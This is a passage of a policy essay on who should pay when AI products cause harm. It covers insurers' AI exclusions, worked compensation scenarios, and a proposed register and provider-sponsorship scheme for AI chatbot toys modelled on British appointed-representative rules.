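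Insurance could back the toymaker's promise, but insurers have become wary of AI. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them offer policies with AI exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to use them yet. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm arising from generative AI from general liability coverage. Amazon requires its larger American sellers to carry liability insurance, but a policy with one of these exclusions might pay nothing if a toy bear gives a child dangerous advice.

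Insurers mainly fear that thousands of products may use the same model, so one fault could produce thousands of claims in the same month. This also makes it hard for big providers to buy enough cover. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources disputed the figure. It also reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had considered setting aside investors' money for claims.

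Some specialists sell AI insurance. Armilla offers policies backed by Lloyd's of London insurers, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company has AI products tested against its own standard before insuring them. An API provider that required such a policy from its riskier customers would also get a second company checking their products.

### Paying a judgment of A$5 million

Suppose the carers' app uses only one provider's model. The model gives a made-up dose, the patient is permanently disabled, and a court awards A$5 million. The developer has A$200,000 and no insurance that covers AI. These figures are invented.

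If only the developer is liable, the patient gets at most A$200,000, or 4% of the award, and the developer closes. If the developer had A$2 million of insurance that covered AI, the patient would get A$2.2 million.

**The provider is liable too, and can recover from the developer.** The patient collects the full A$5 million from the provider, which recovers the developer's A$200,000 and bears the remaining A$4.8 million. That is about 0.1% of annual revenue for a provider with revenue of A$5 billion. The same loss would bankrupt a reseller with revenue of A$3 million, leaving the patient in the same position as the clients of the insolvent licensees. This rule works only if small providers must also hold insurance or capital.

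**Providers fund a pool.** The developer pays what it has, and a fund financed by all API providers pays the rest, up to A$1 million per claim. The patient gets A$1.2 million, including A$1 million from the fund. If providers contribute in proportion to revenue, and the developer's own provider has 30% of the market, that provider pays A$300,000 and its competitors pay A$700,000.

| | Patient receives | Developer pays | Its provider pays | Other providers pay | Patient's unpaid loss |
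|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer only | A$0.2m | A$0.2m | 0 | 0 | A$4.8m |
| Provider liable, with recourse | A$5m | A$0.2m | A$4.8m | 0 | 0 |
| Provider-funded pool | A$1.2m | A$0.2m | A$0.3m | A$0.7m | A$3.8m |

Raising the pool's limit would fix the patient's problem, but the provider would still have little reason to be careful. With no limit, it would pay 30% of the A$4.8 million, or A$1.44 million, and it would pay the same 30% when a competitor's customer hurt somebody. Careful providers would be subsidising careless ones, which is what Australia's advisers are complaining about. The pool could charge more to providers with worse records, or reclaim its payments from a provider that ignored obvious warnings.

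A pool makes more sense as a backstop to a rule that holds the provider liable. It would then pay only when the provider itself had failed, so it could be much smaller. Developers who run open models on their own machines remain a problem, because they buy nothing from a provider and so pay no levy. If the pool compensated the people they hurt, API customers would pay for it through higher prices.

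## A worked scheme for children's toys

Talking toys are probably the easiest category for trying all these rules together, because there are few of them compared with other AI applications and each comes in a box with a company's name on it. Two American states have temporarily banned toys with AI chatbots. California's ban on toys with companion chatbots lasts until January 2031 (GovBuddy, *SB 867*, 2026), and the governor of New York signed a five-year ban in November (King, *New York bans AI chatbot toys*, 2026). Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), penalties can reach $15,000 a day for each violation. They apply to anyone who "operates or provides" the AI companion in a toy, which might include the API provider.

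The office of Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote California's ban, says the ban gives lawmakers time to modernise the rules. States with bans will need rules of some kind when the bans expire, and other places need them now. The scheme below, which no legislature has considered, combines the licensee rules that seem to suit toys. Its time limits and amounts are only suggestions.

### Getting a bear onto the register

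Suppose a small company wants to sell Barnaby, a talking bear for children aged four to seven. Under the scheme, it would be a crime to sell a toy that uses an AI model to make up its own sentences unless the toy is on a public register. An API provider could sponsor Barnaby and accept responsibility for it in writing. A company that runs its own model, or can't find a sponsor, would need its own licence from the regulator.

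The law would have to define a toy by how companies sell it. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), which tested three AI toys, describes toys labelled for ages 13 and over whose advertising features children aged three to eight. In June, California's bill covered products "designed or intended by the manufacturer" for children's play, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 867* (2026). The final law also covers products marketed for it, which is better. But California bans only chatbots that can sustain a relationship over several conversations. A maker could argue that this excludes a toy whose memory is erased overnight, even though such a toy could still tell a child where to find matches.

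Before giving Barnaby's maker access, the provider would verify the company and the people who control it, check their insurance, and ask whether another provider had ever closed their accounts. It would also examine things it can't see through its servers, such as the box, the phone app and a sample bear. It would then notify the regulator 30 days before the bear goes on sale. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Spotlight on the appointed representatives regime* explains that the FCA first proposed 60 days' notice for financial representatives and then settled on 30. A toymaker that missed Christmas because of a 60-day wait might lose most of its sales for the year.

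The written scope would be a standard form. The form for Barnaby would state the age range and forbid conversations about sex, weapons, drugs and medicines. It would set out what the bear must do if a child says she is hurt. Barnaby could not ask her to keep secrets from her parents, claim to miss her or beg her to stay. It would stop talking after an hour a day. The toymaker could not sell the conversations or train models on them, and would have to let parents read and delete them.

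In a poll by Common Sense Media, 42% of parents wanted AI toys to save no data. The scheme can't offer that, because a provider without records couldn't review the toys' conversations, just as banks couldn't review messages their staff sent on WhatsApp. It could require the toymaker and the provider to delete each conversation after 30 days unless a reviewer is investigating it.

An independent laboratory would test Barnaby before it goes on sale, and again whenever the toymaker changes the model or the system prompt. Its testers would talk to the bear for hours at a stretch, because the safeguards in PIRG's tests weakened as conversations went on. Adult testers would still miss some problems. *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer* (Hinduja, 2026) describes a University of Cambridge study in which 14 young children played with an AI toy. When a three-year-old said "I'm sad",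 the toy misunderstood, called itself a happy little bot and changed the subject. An adult who speaks clearly might never trigger that mistake, so the laboratory would also need some children as testers, with their parents in the room.

The regulator would have to choose a pass mark. Common Sense Media judged 27% of the outputs in its assessment unsuitable for children, although its testers deliberately raised sensitive subjects. Even if Barnaby gave no dangerous answer in 1,000 attempts, its true failure rate on that kind of question could be as high as about 0.3%. If 10,000 bears each answered 100 such questions a day, that could mean up to 3,000 dangerous answers a day. Children mostly ask easier questions than testers do, so the real number should be much lower, but the test alone wouldn't show how much lower.

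### After the bear is on sale

The provider's software would read every conversation and score it against Barnaby's scope instead of the general usage policy. People would read the worst-scoring conversations and a small random sample, and every few months somebody would buy a bear from a shop and talk to it. Each month the toymaker would report how many bears are in use, how long children talk to them, and every complaint. Complaints alone would miss a lot. Only 4% of parents whose children use AI toys told Common Sense Media that the toy had said something inappropriate, but 33% weren't sure.

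British licensees send the FCA figures on their representatives' revenue and complaints once a year, within 60 business days of their accounting date. Annual reporting would be far too slow if a toy bear were telling children how to light matches. The toymaker and the provider would each have three days to report a serious incident, so neither could hide one unless the other also failed to report it. The box would name the provider so that parents could complain to it as well as to the toymaker.

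A provider that removed Barnaby would record its reason where other providers could see it, and the toymaker could appeal to the regulator. Bears that families had already bought would go silent when the account closed. British licensees have to arrange for somebody to finish a departing representative's work, and the equivalent for a toy is a mode that works without the provider's model. Mattel's 2015 Hello Barbie chose its replies from thousands of prewritten lines. Barnaby could carry a few hundred recorded songs and stories.

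The provider would owe compensation to anyone hurt by what a registered bear says or fails to say, even if the toymaker had ignored the scope. It could reclaim the money from the toymaker. It would owe nothing for a swallowed button eye or an overheated battery, which have nothing to do with the model. For harm caused by an unregistered toy secretly using its model, the provider would have a defence if it could prove that it had searched properly for such toys.

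Every year the regulator would inspect the provider's list of toys, its test results, its staffing and the cases in which an executive overruled a reviewer. Inspectors could also open accounts as fictitious toymakers, as PIRG did, and measure how long the provider took to notice. This would harm no one, whereas financial regulators can't easily plant a crooked adviser at a licensee because real clients might lose money.

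| Part of the scheme | Financial rule it copies | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Register | The UK's ban on unlicensed business, with its exemption for representatives | AI has no such ban, so a law must create one; the register lists products |
| Checks before access | The FCA's 30-day notice and the American Form U4 | The provider examines the product as well as the company |
| Written scope | The British licensee's written acceptance | It binds the toymaker but doesn't limit the family's claim |
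| Testing | RI Advice's pre-vetting of written advice | A laboratory tests the toy, since nobody can vet each answer before the child hears it |
| Monitoring | FINRA's rules on reviewing transactions and messages | Software reads everything, and people buy the toy |
| Incident reports | British licensees' annual returns on complaints | Three days instead of a year, from both companies |
| Removal | Form U5 and the British duty to finish clients' work | The toymaker can appeal, and the toy has a recorded mode |
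| Attribution | Australia's rule for registered toys, America's section 20(a) for unregistered ones | Covers anyone hurt, whether or not they bought the toy or relied on it |
| Inspection | The FCA's annual reviews and self-assessments | The regulator can test the provider with imaginary toymakers |

### Twelve reviewers or 59,000

Suppose there are 200 registered toys and each needs 100 hours of the providers' staff time a year. About 25 hours would go to the company, the box and the app, 35 to testing, 30 to reading conversations, and 10 to complaints and paperwork. The total is 20,000 hours, which 12 full-time reviewers could cover if each works 1,700 hours a year. At $100,000 each, they would cost $1.2 million, or about $6,000 a toy.

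All of these figures are assumptions, and the number of toys is the most doubtful. In March 2026 two senators wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, that an Amazon search for "AI toys" returned more than 2,000 results (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). Many are probably duplicates or toys without a chatbot, but 2,000 distinct toys with chatbots would need about 118 reviewers.

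Giving a million applications the same attention would take 100 million hours, or about 59,000 people, and cost $5.9 billion a year. Even the 10,000 children's products in the earlier example would need almost 600 reviewers, which only a large provider could pay for. Supervision this close therefore only makes sense for categories with a few thousand products at most, where a bad product can seriously hurt people who can't protect themselves. A recipe app should get only an automated check.

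Software could do much of the work. A program can pose as a four-year-old and talk to a toy all night, and AI agents can check company records or compare a toy's advertising with its registration. If automation cut the 100 hours to 20, the 200 toys would need two or three people, but a million applications would still need nearly 12,000.

Alternatively, software could review everything and people could look only at the applications it flagged. In the earlier example it flagged 10,940 out of a million, which 64 people could handle at ten hours each. But they would only investigate problems that the software could detect, and conversations wouldn't show that a toy's microphone never switches off. Automation makes light supervision of every application practical, but it doesn't provide the kind of supervision that 12 people could give 200 toys.

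The software also needs checking, because a model used to review its own answers may miss its own errors. A regulator could let the provider cut its hours of human review once the software had matched human reviewers on the same sample of toys, including some with planted faults. If the software then missed something, the provider would be responsible, just as RI Advice was responsible for the vetting team at ANZ.

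### Three failures

**The maker hides its purpose.** A company tells the provider that its product is a language-practice app for adults, but it sells Mimi, an unregistered talking rabbit for three-year-olds. If the system prompt mentions small children, the provider's software should detect this. If a large shop stocks Mimi, it will notice that the toy has no registration number. But a maker that leaves children out of the prompt and sells only through its own website might go unnoticed until a parent or consumer group complains.

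The maker has then committed a crime, not just broken a usage policy. Mimi's victims may still go without compensation, because the provider has a defence if it searched properly and the maker may be broke. Removing the defence would help them, but every provider would then pay for harm caused by liars it couldn't have caught, and would pass the cost on to honest developers. A small fund paid for by sponsors could compensate these victims instead.

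**The maker switches to an open-weight model.** After selling 50,000 Barnaby bears, the toymaker downloads a free model and runs it on its own server to save money. The bears sound the same, but the provider sees its traffic from Barnaby fall to almost nothing while the toymaker still reports 50,000 bears in use. The provider would have to ask why and, if the answer wasn't good enough, tell the regulator, which would suspend the registration until the toymaker got its own licence.

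The provider would stay responsible for Barnaby until it told the regulator, so it would have a strong reason to watch the traffic. This is stricter than the financial rule, under which a licensee remains responsible only for accepted business done before the representative left. A toymaker could move a fifth of its traffic to another provider and hide the change by reporting fewer bears. To catch that, the provider would have to buy several bears and check that their conversations appear in its logs.

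**The toy does harm only through months of attachment.** Every evening Barnaby, a talking toy bear, tells six-year-old Ella that she is its best friend and that nobody understands her as well as it does. After eight months she won't go to other children's houses and cries while the bear is charging. None of its answers mentioned a banned topic.

The scheme would have to address this mainly through design rules. Common Sense Media found that toys build bonds by remembering conversations, using the child's name and personalising their replies. Some advertise constant companionship but limit free use to 30 hours a month, so a child's attachment helps sell the subscription. Lawmakers have begun to restrict such features in chatbots generally. A New York law signed in October requires companies to block "harmful features" for under-18s, including pretending to be a friend (Yanes, 2026, *New law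 signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*). California's new chatbot law, which OpenAI supported, sets time limits for minors (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

The toymaker's monthly figures would help enforce the one-hour limit without anyone reading Ella's conversations. The laboratory could also have a program play a lonely child for 200 simulated evenings and check whether the bear grew more possessive. But a simulated child can't show what happens to a real one, and Hinduja argues that an afternoon in a laboratory can't either. He says researchers need to study the toys while families use them, which is one of his reasons for opposing bans. Regulators could make sponsors fund a study that follows volunteer families for a year.

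Ella's parents would be unlikely to get compensation, because they would have to show that the bear caused her withdrawal, and she might also have changed schools or lost a grandparent that year. Making the provider responsible therefore gives it much less reason to prevent this harm than to prevent advice about matches.

### Objections to the scheme

One objection is that providers would become private regulators, deciding which toys may be sold. The senators complain in their letter about OpenAI's collaboration with Mattel, and a start-up that needed OpenAI's approval for its doll would be asking a business partner of the company that makes Barbie. Providers already have this power, and a toymaker they suspend has nobody else to appeal to. The scheme would give toymakers published standards, written reasons, an appeal and the option of their own licence. But it would still increase the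 providers' power, because a toymaker that lost its sponsor would need another one or a licence to keep selling legally.

Small developers would also find the scheme expensive. If the provider passes on the $6,000 for reviewing Barnaby, it adds 12 cents to each bear for a company that sells 50,000 a year and $12 for one that sells 500. The smaller company would also pay for a laboratory and insurance. The scheme is still cheaper than requiring every toymaker to hold its own licence. In finance, the FCA's *Improving the Appointed Representatives regime* credits the British system with encouraging competition and giving firms access to the market. The cost matters less for toys than in other categories, because a child who can't have a talking bear can have an ordinary one. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, which opposes a New York bill on chatbots,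 argues that lower-income students who use AI in place of a private tutor would suffer most if companies withdrew their tools.

Providers might also refuse to sponsor any toys. Suppose the provider earns $2 a year from each of 50,000 bears, or $100,000, and pays for the review itself. It breaks even if the bears cause one $500,000 claim about every five years. If it expects more claims, it should raise its price or stop sponsoring the bears. At $7 a bear it could afford a claim every 18 months, and parents who pay $99 for a bear might accept that. If no price covers the claims, the toy costs other people more than its buyers will pay, and refusing it is reasonable.

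The argument is weaker when a product does a lot of good that its provider isn't paid for. An app that helps carers with medicines might save lives, but the provider would earn a few dollars from it and face the full cost of every mistake. Williams and colleagues have a similar worry about modified models. Legislators could limit a provider's liability for such products, or accept proof of good supervision as a defence. For toys, a full duty to compensate seems easier to justify.

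### The fall in British licensees

The last common objection is that supervision favours big firms. A provider that sponsors five toys still needs reviewers, lawyers and a relationship with a laboratory, while one with 100 toys spreads those costs across more products. Britain has some evidence on this because the FCA tightened its rules for licensees in 2022. FX News Group's *FCA sets new rules to improve oversight of Appointed Representatives* reported the estimate in the first row of the table, which the FCA gave when it announced the rules that August. Financial Planning Today's *Number of appointed reps continues to fall* provides the February 2025 figures, and the later ones come from the FCA and Professional Adviser.

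| | Licensees | Representatives | Representatives per licensee |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 (estimate) | 3,400 | 37,000 | 10.9 |
| February 2025 | 2,571 | 33,839 | 13.2 |
| March 2026 | 2,431 | 33,347 | 13.7 |
| September 2026 | 2,380 | 33,311 | 14.0 |

The number of licensees has fallen by 30%, but the number of representatives by only 10%, as one would expect if supervision had become too expensive for small licensees and their representatives had moved to larger ones. One licensee, St James's Place, had 2,776 representative firms in January 2026, according to MoneyAge's *AR firms across wealth networks rise slightly in 2025*. That is about one in 12 of all representatives. The fall has also slowed, from 7% in the year to February 2025 to 4% in the year to September 2026, which fits a one-off departure of firms that didn't want to meet the new rules.

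But the rules may not be the main cause. The 3,400 was a round estimate, and the FCA may have counted differently then. The number of representatives in general insurance has been falling since 2011, long before the rules, and it fell by another 311 in the year to September 2026, the largest fall in any sector (Kenning, 2026, *GI ARs number continues downward march*). Licensees have probably also been ending appointments that existed only on paper, since the FCA has been asking them to explain inactive representatives (Baxter, *FCA urges principal firms to strengthen inactive AR oversight*). A licensee that ended its only appointment, of an inactive representative, would drop out of the count without any client noticing.

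Enforcement probably directly explains very little of the fall in the number of licensees. The FCA restricted ten licensees over one six-month period (Gulliver-Needham, *FCA restricts ten principal firms after toughening AR rules*), but about 1,000 have gone. Mergers may explain more. Representatives' regulated revenue rose by about 7% in 2025, and the head of a mortgage broker quoted in *AR market continues to consolidate as income climbs* (Jones, 2026) calls the change consolidation rather than contraction. The published figures don't include the departed licensees' reasons for leaving, so the best test would be to ask them.

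Even if the rules caused the whole fall, most representatives still found a licensee, so access suffered less than competition among licensees. AI would start from a worse position, because Britain still has more than 2,000 licensees, while a toymaker might have only ten sponsors to choose from. Independent sponsors could add to that number by supervising toys for a fee without running a model themselves. Lanterne, a licensee for hire with one full-time employee, shows the risk of understaffing in such firms, so a regulator would have to require adequate staff and insurance before letting anyone act as an independent sponsor.

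### Other ways to regulate the bear

| | Maker hides its purpose | Maker switches to an open-weight model | Months of attachment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsorship by the provider | Prompt searches and shops catch some | Traffic figures reveal a full switch | Design rules help; compensation unlikely |
| Product liability | Family can still sue | Claim against the toymaker continues | Very hard to prove |
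| Independent certification | Helps only if shops or the law demand a certificate | Certificate may describe the old model | Short tests miss it |
| App-store checks | Store sees the advertising and age rating | Store sees no change | Store doesn't see the child's use of the bear |
| Licensing the toymaker | Regulator must find it without the provider's logs | Licence still applies | Regulator can set design rules and order studies |

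Product liability needs no register or reviewers, and the EU's new directive extends it to the provider if its model was defective. But it pays only after somebody is hurt, and only if the family can find a company with money. Ella's parents would also have to prove a defect, a medically recognised injury and the link between them.

Certification would help inform parents. According to Hinduja, the Cambridge researchers wanted tests with children before release, and labels showing what a toy records and what age it was tested for. A certificate would have to name the model and lapse when the toymaker changed it. The certifier's independence also matters, since InterPrac allegedly relied on ratings that the funds' own managers had paid for. The regulator could avoid this conflict of interest by choosing the laboratory and billing the toymaker.

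Many talking toys need a phone app to connect to the internet, so Apple and Google could refuse apps for unregistered toys. That would stop a maker like Mimi's from bypassing shops by selling through its own website, unless the toy worked without an app. But the toymaker can change the model on its server without updating the app, so app stores are better at keeping unregistered toys out than at supervising registered ones.

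Licensing the toymaker directly is the strongest alternative. The licence would cover the bear whatever model it used, and the 12 reviewers would work for a regulator that doesn't sell models or have a partnership with a toy company. Lawmakers don't have to choose between a ban and no rules, although politics may leave them only those options. Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys* reported that a Maryland bill to regulate AI toys died. The bans in California and New York became law.

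A toymaker's licence alone doesn't let the regulator search a provider's system prompts for unregistered toys, and a small toymaker may not be able to pay a large claim. A law could fix both problems by licensing the toymaker and requiring its provider to monitor the conversations, search for unregistered toys and pay what the toymaker can't. With only 200 toys to license, this combination would probably work better than leaving admission to the providers. Sponsorship becomes more attractive when a category has thousands of products and the regulator can't hire enough people to license them all.
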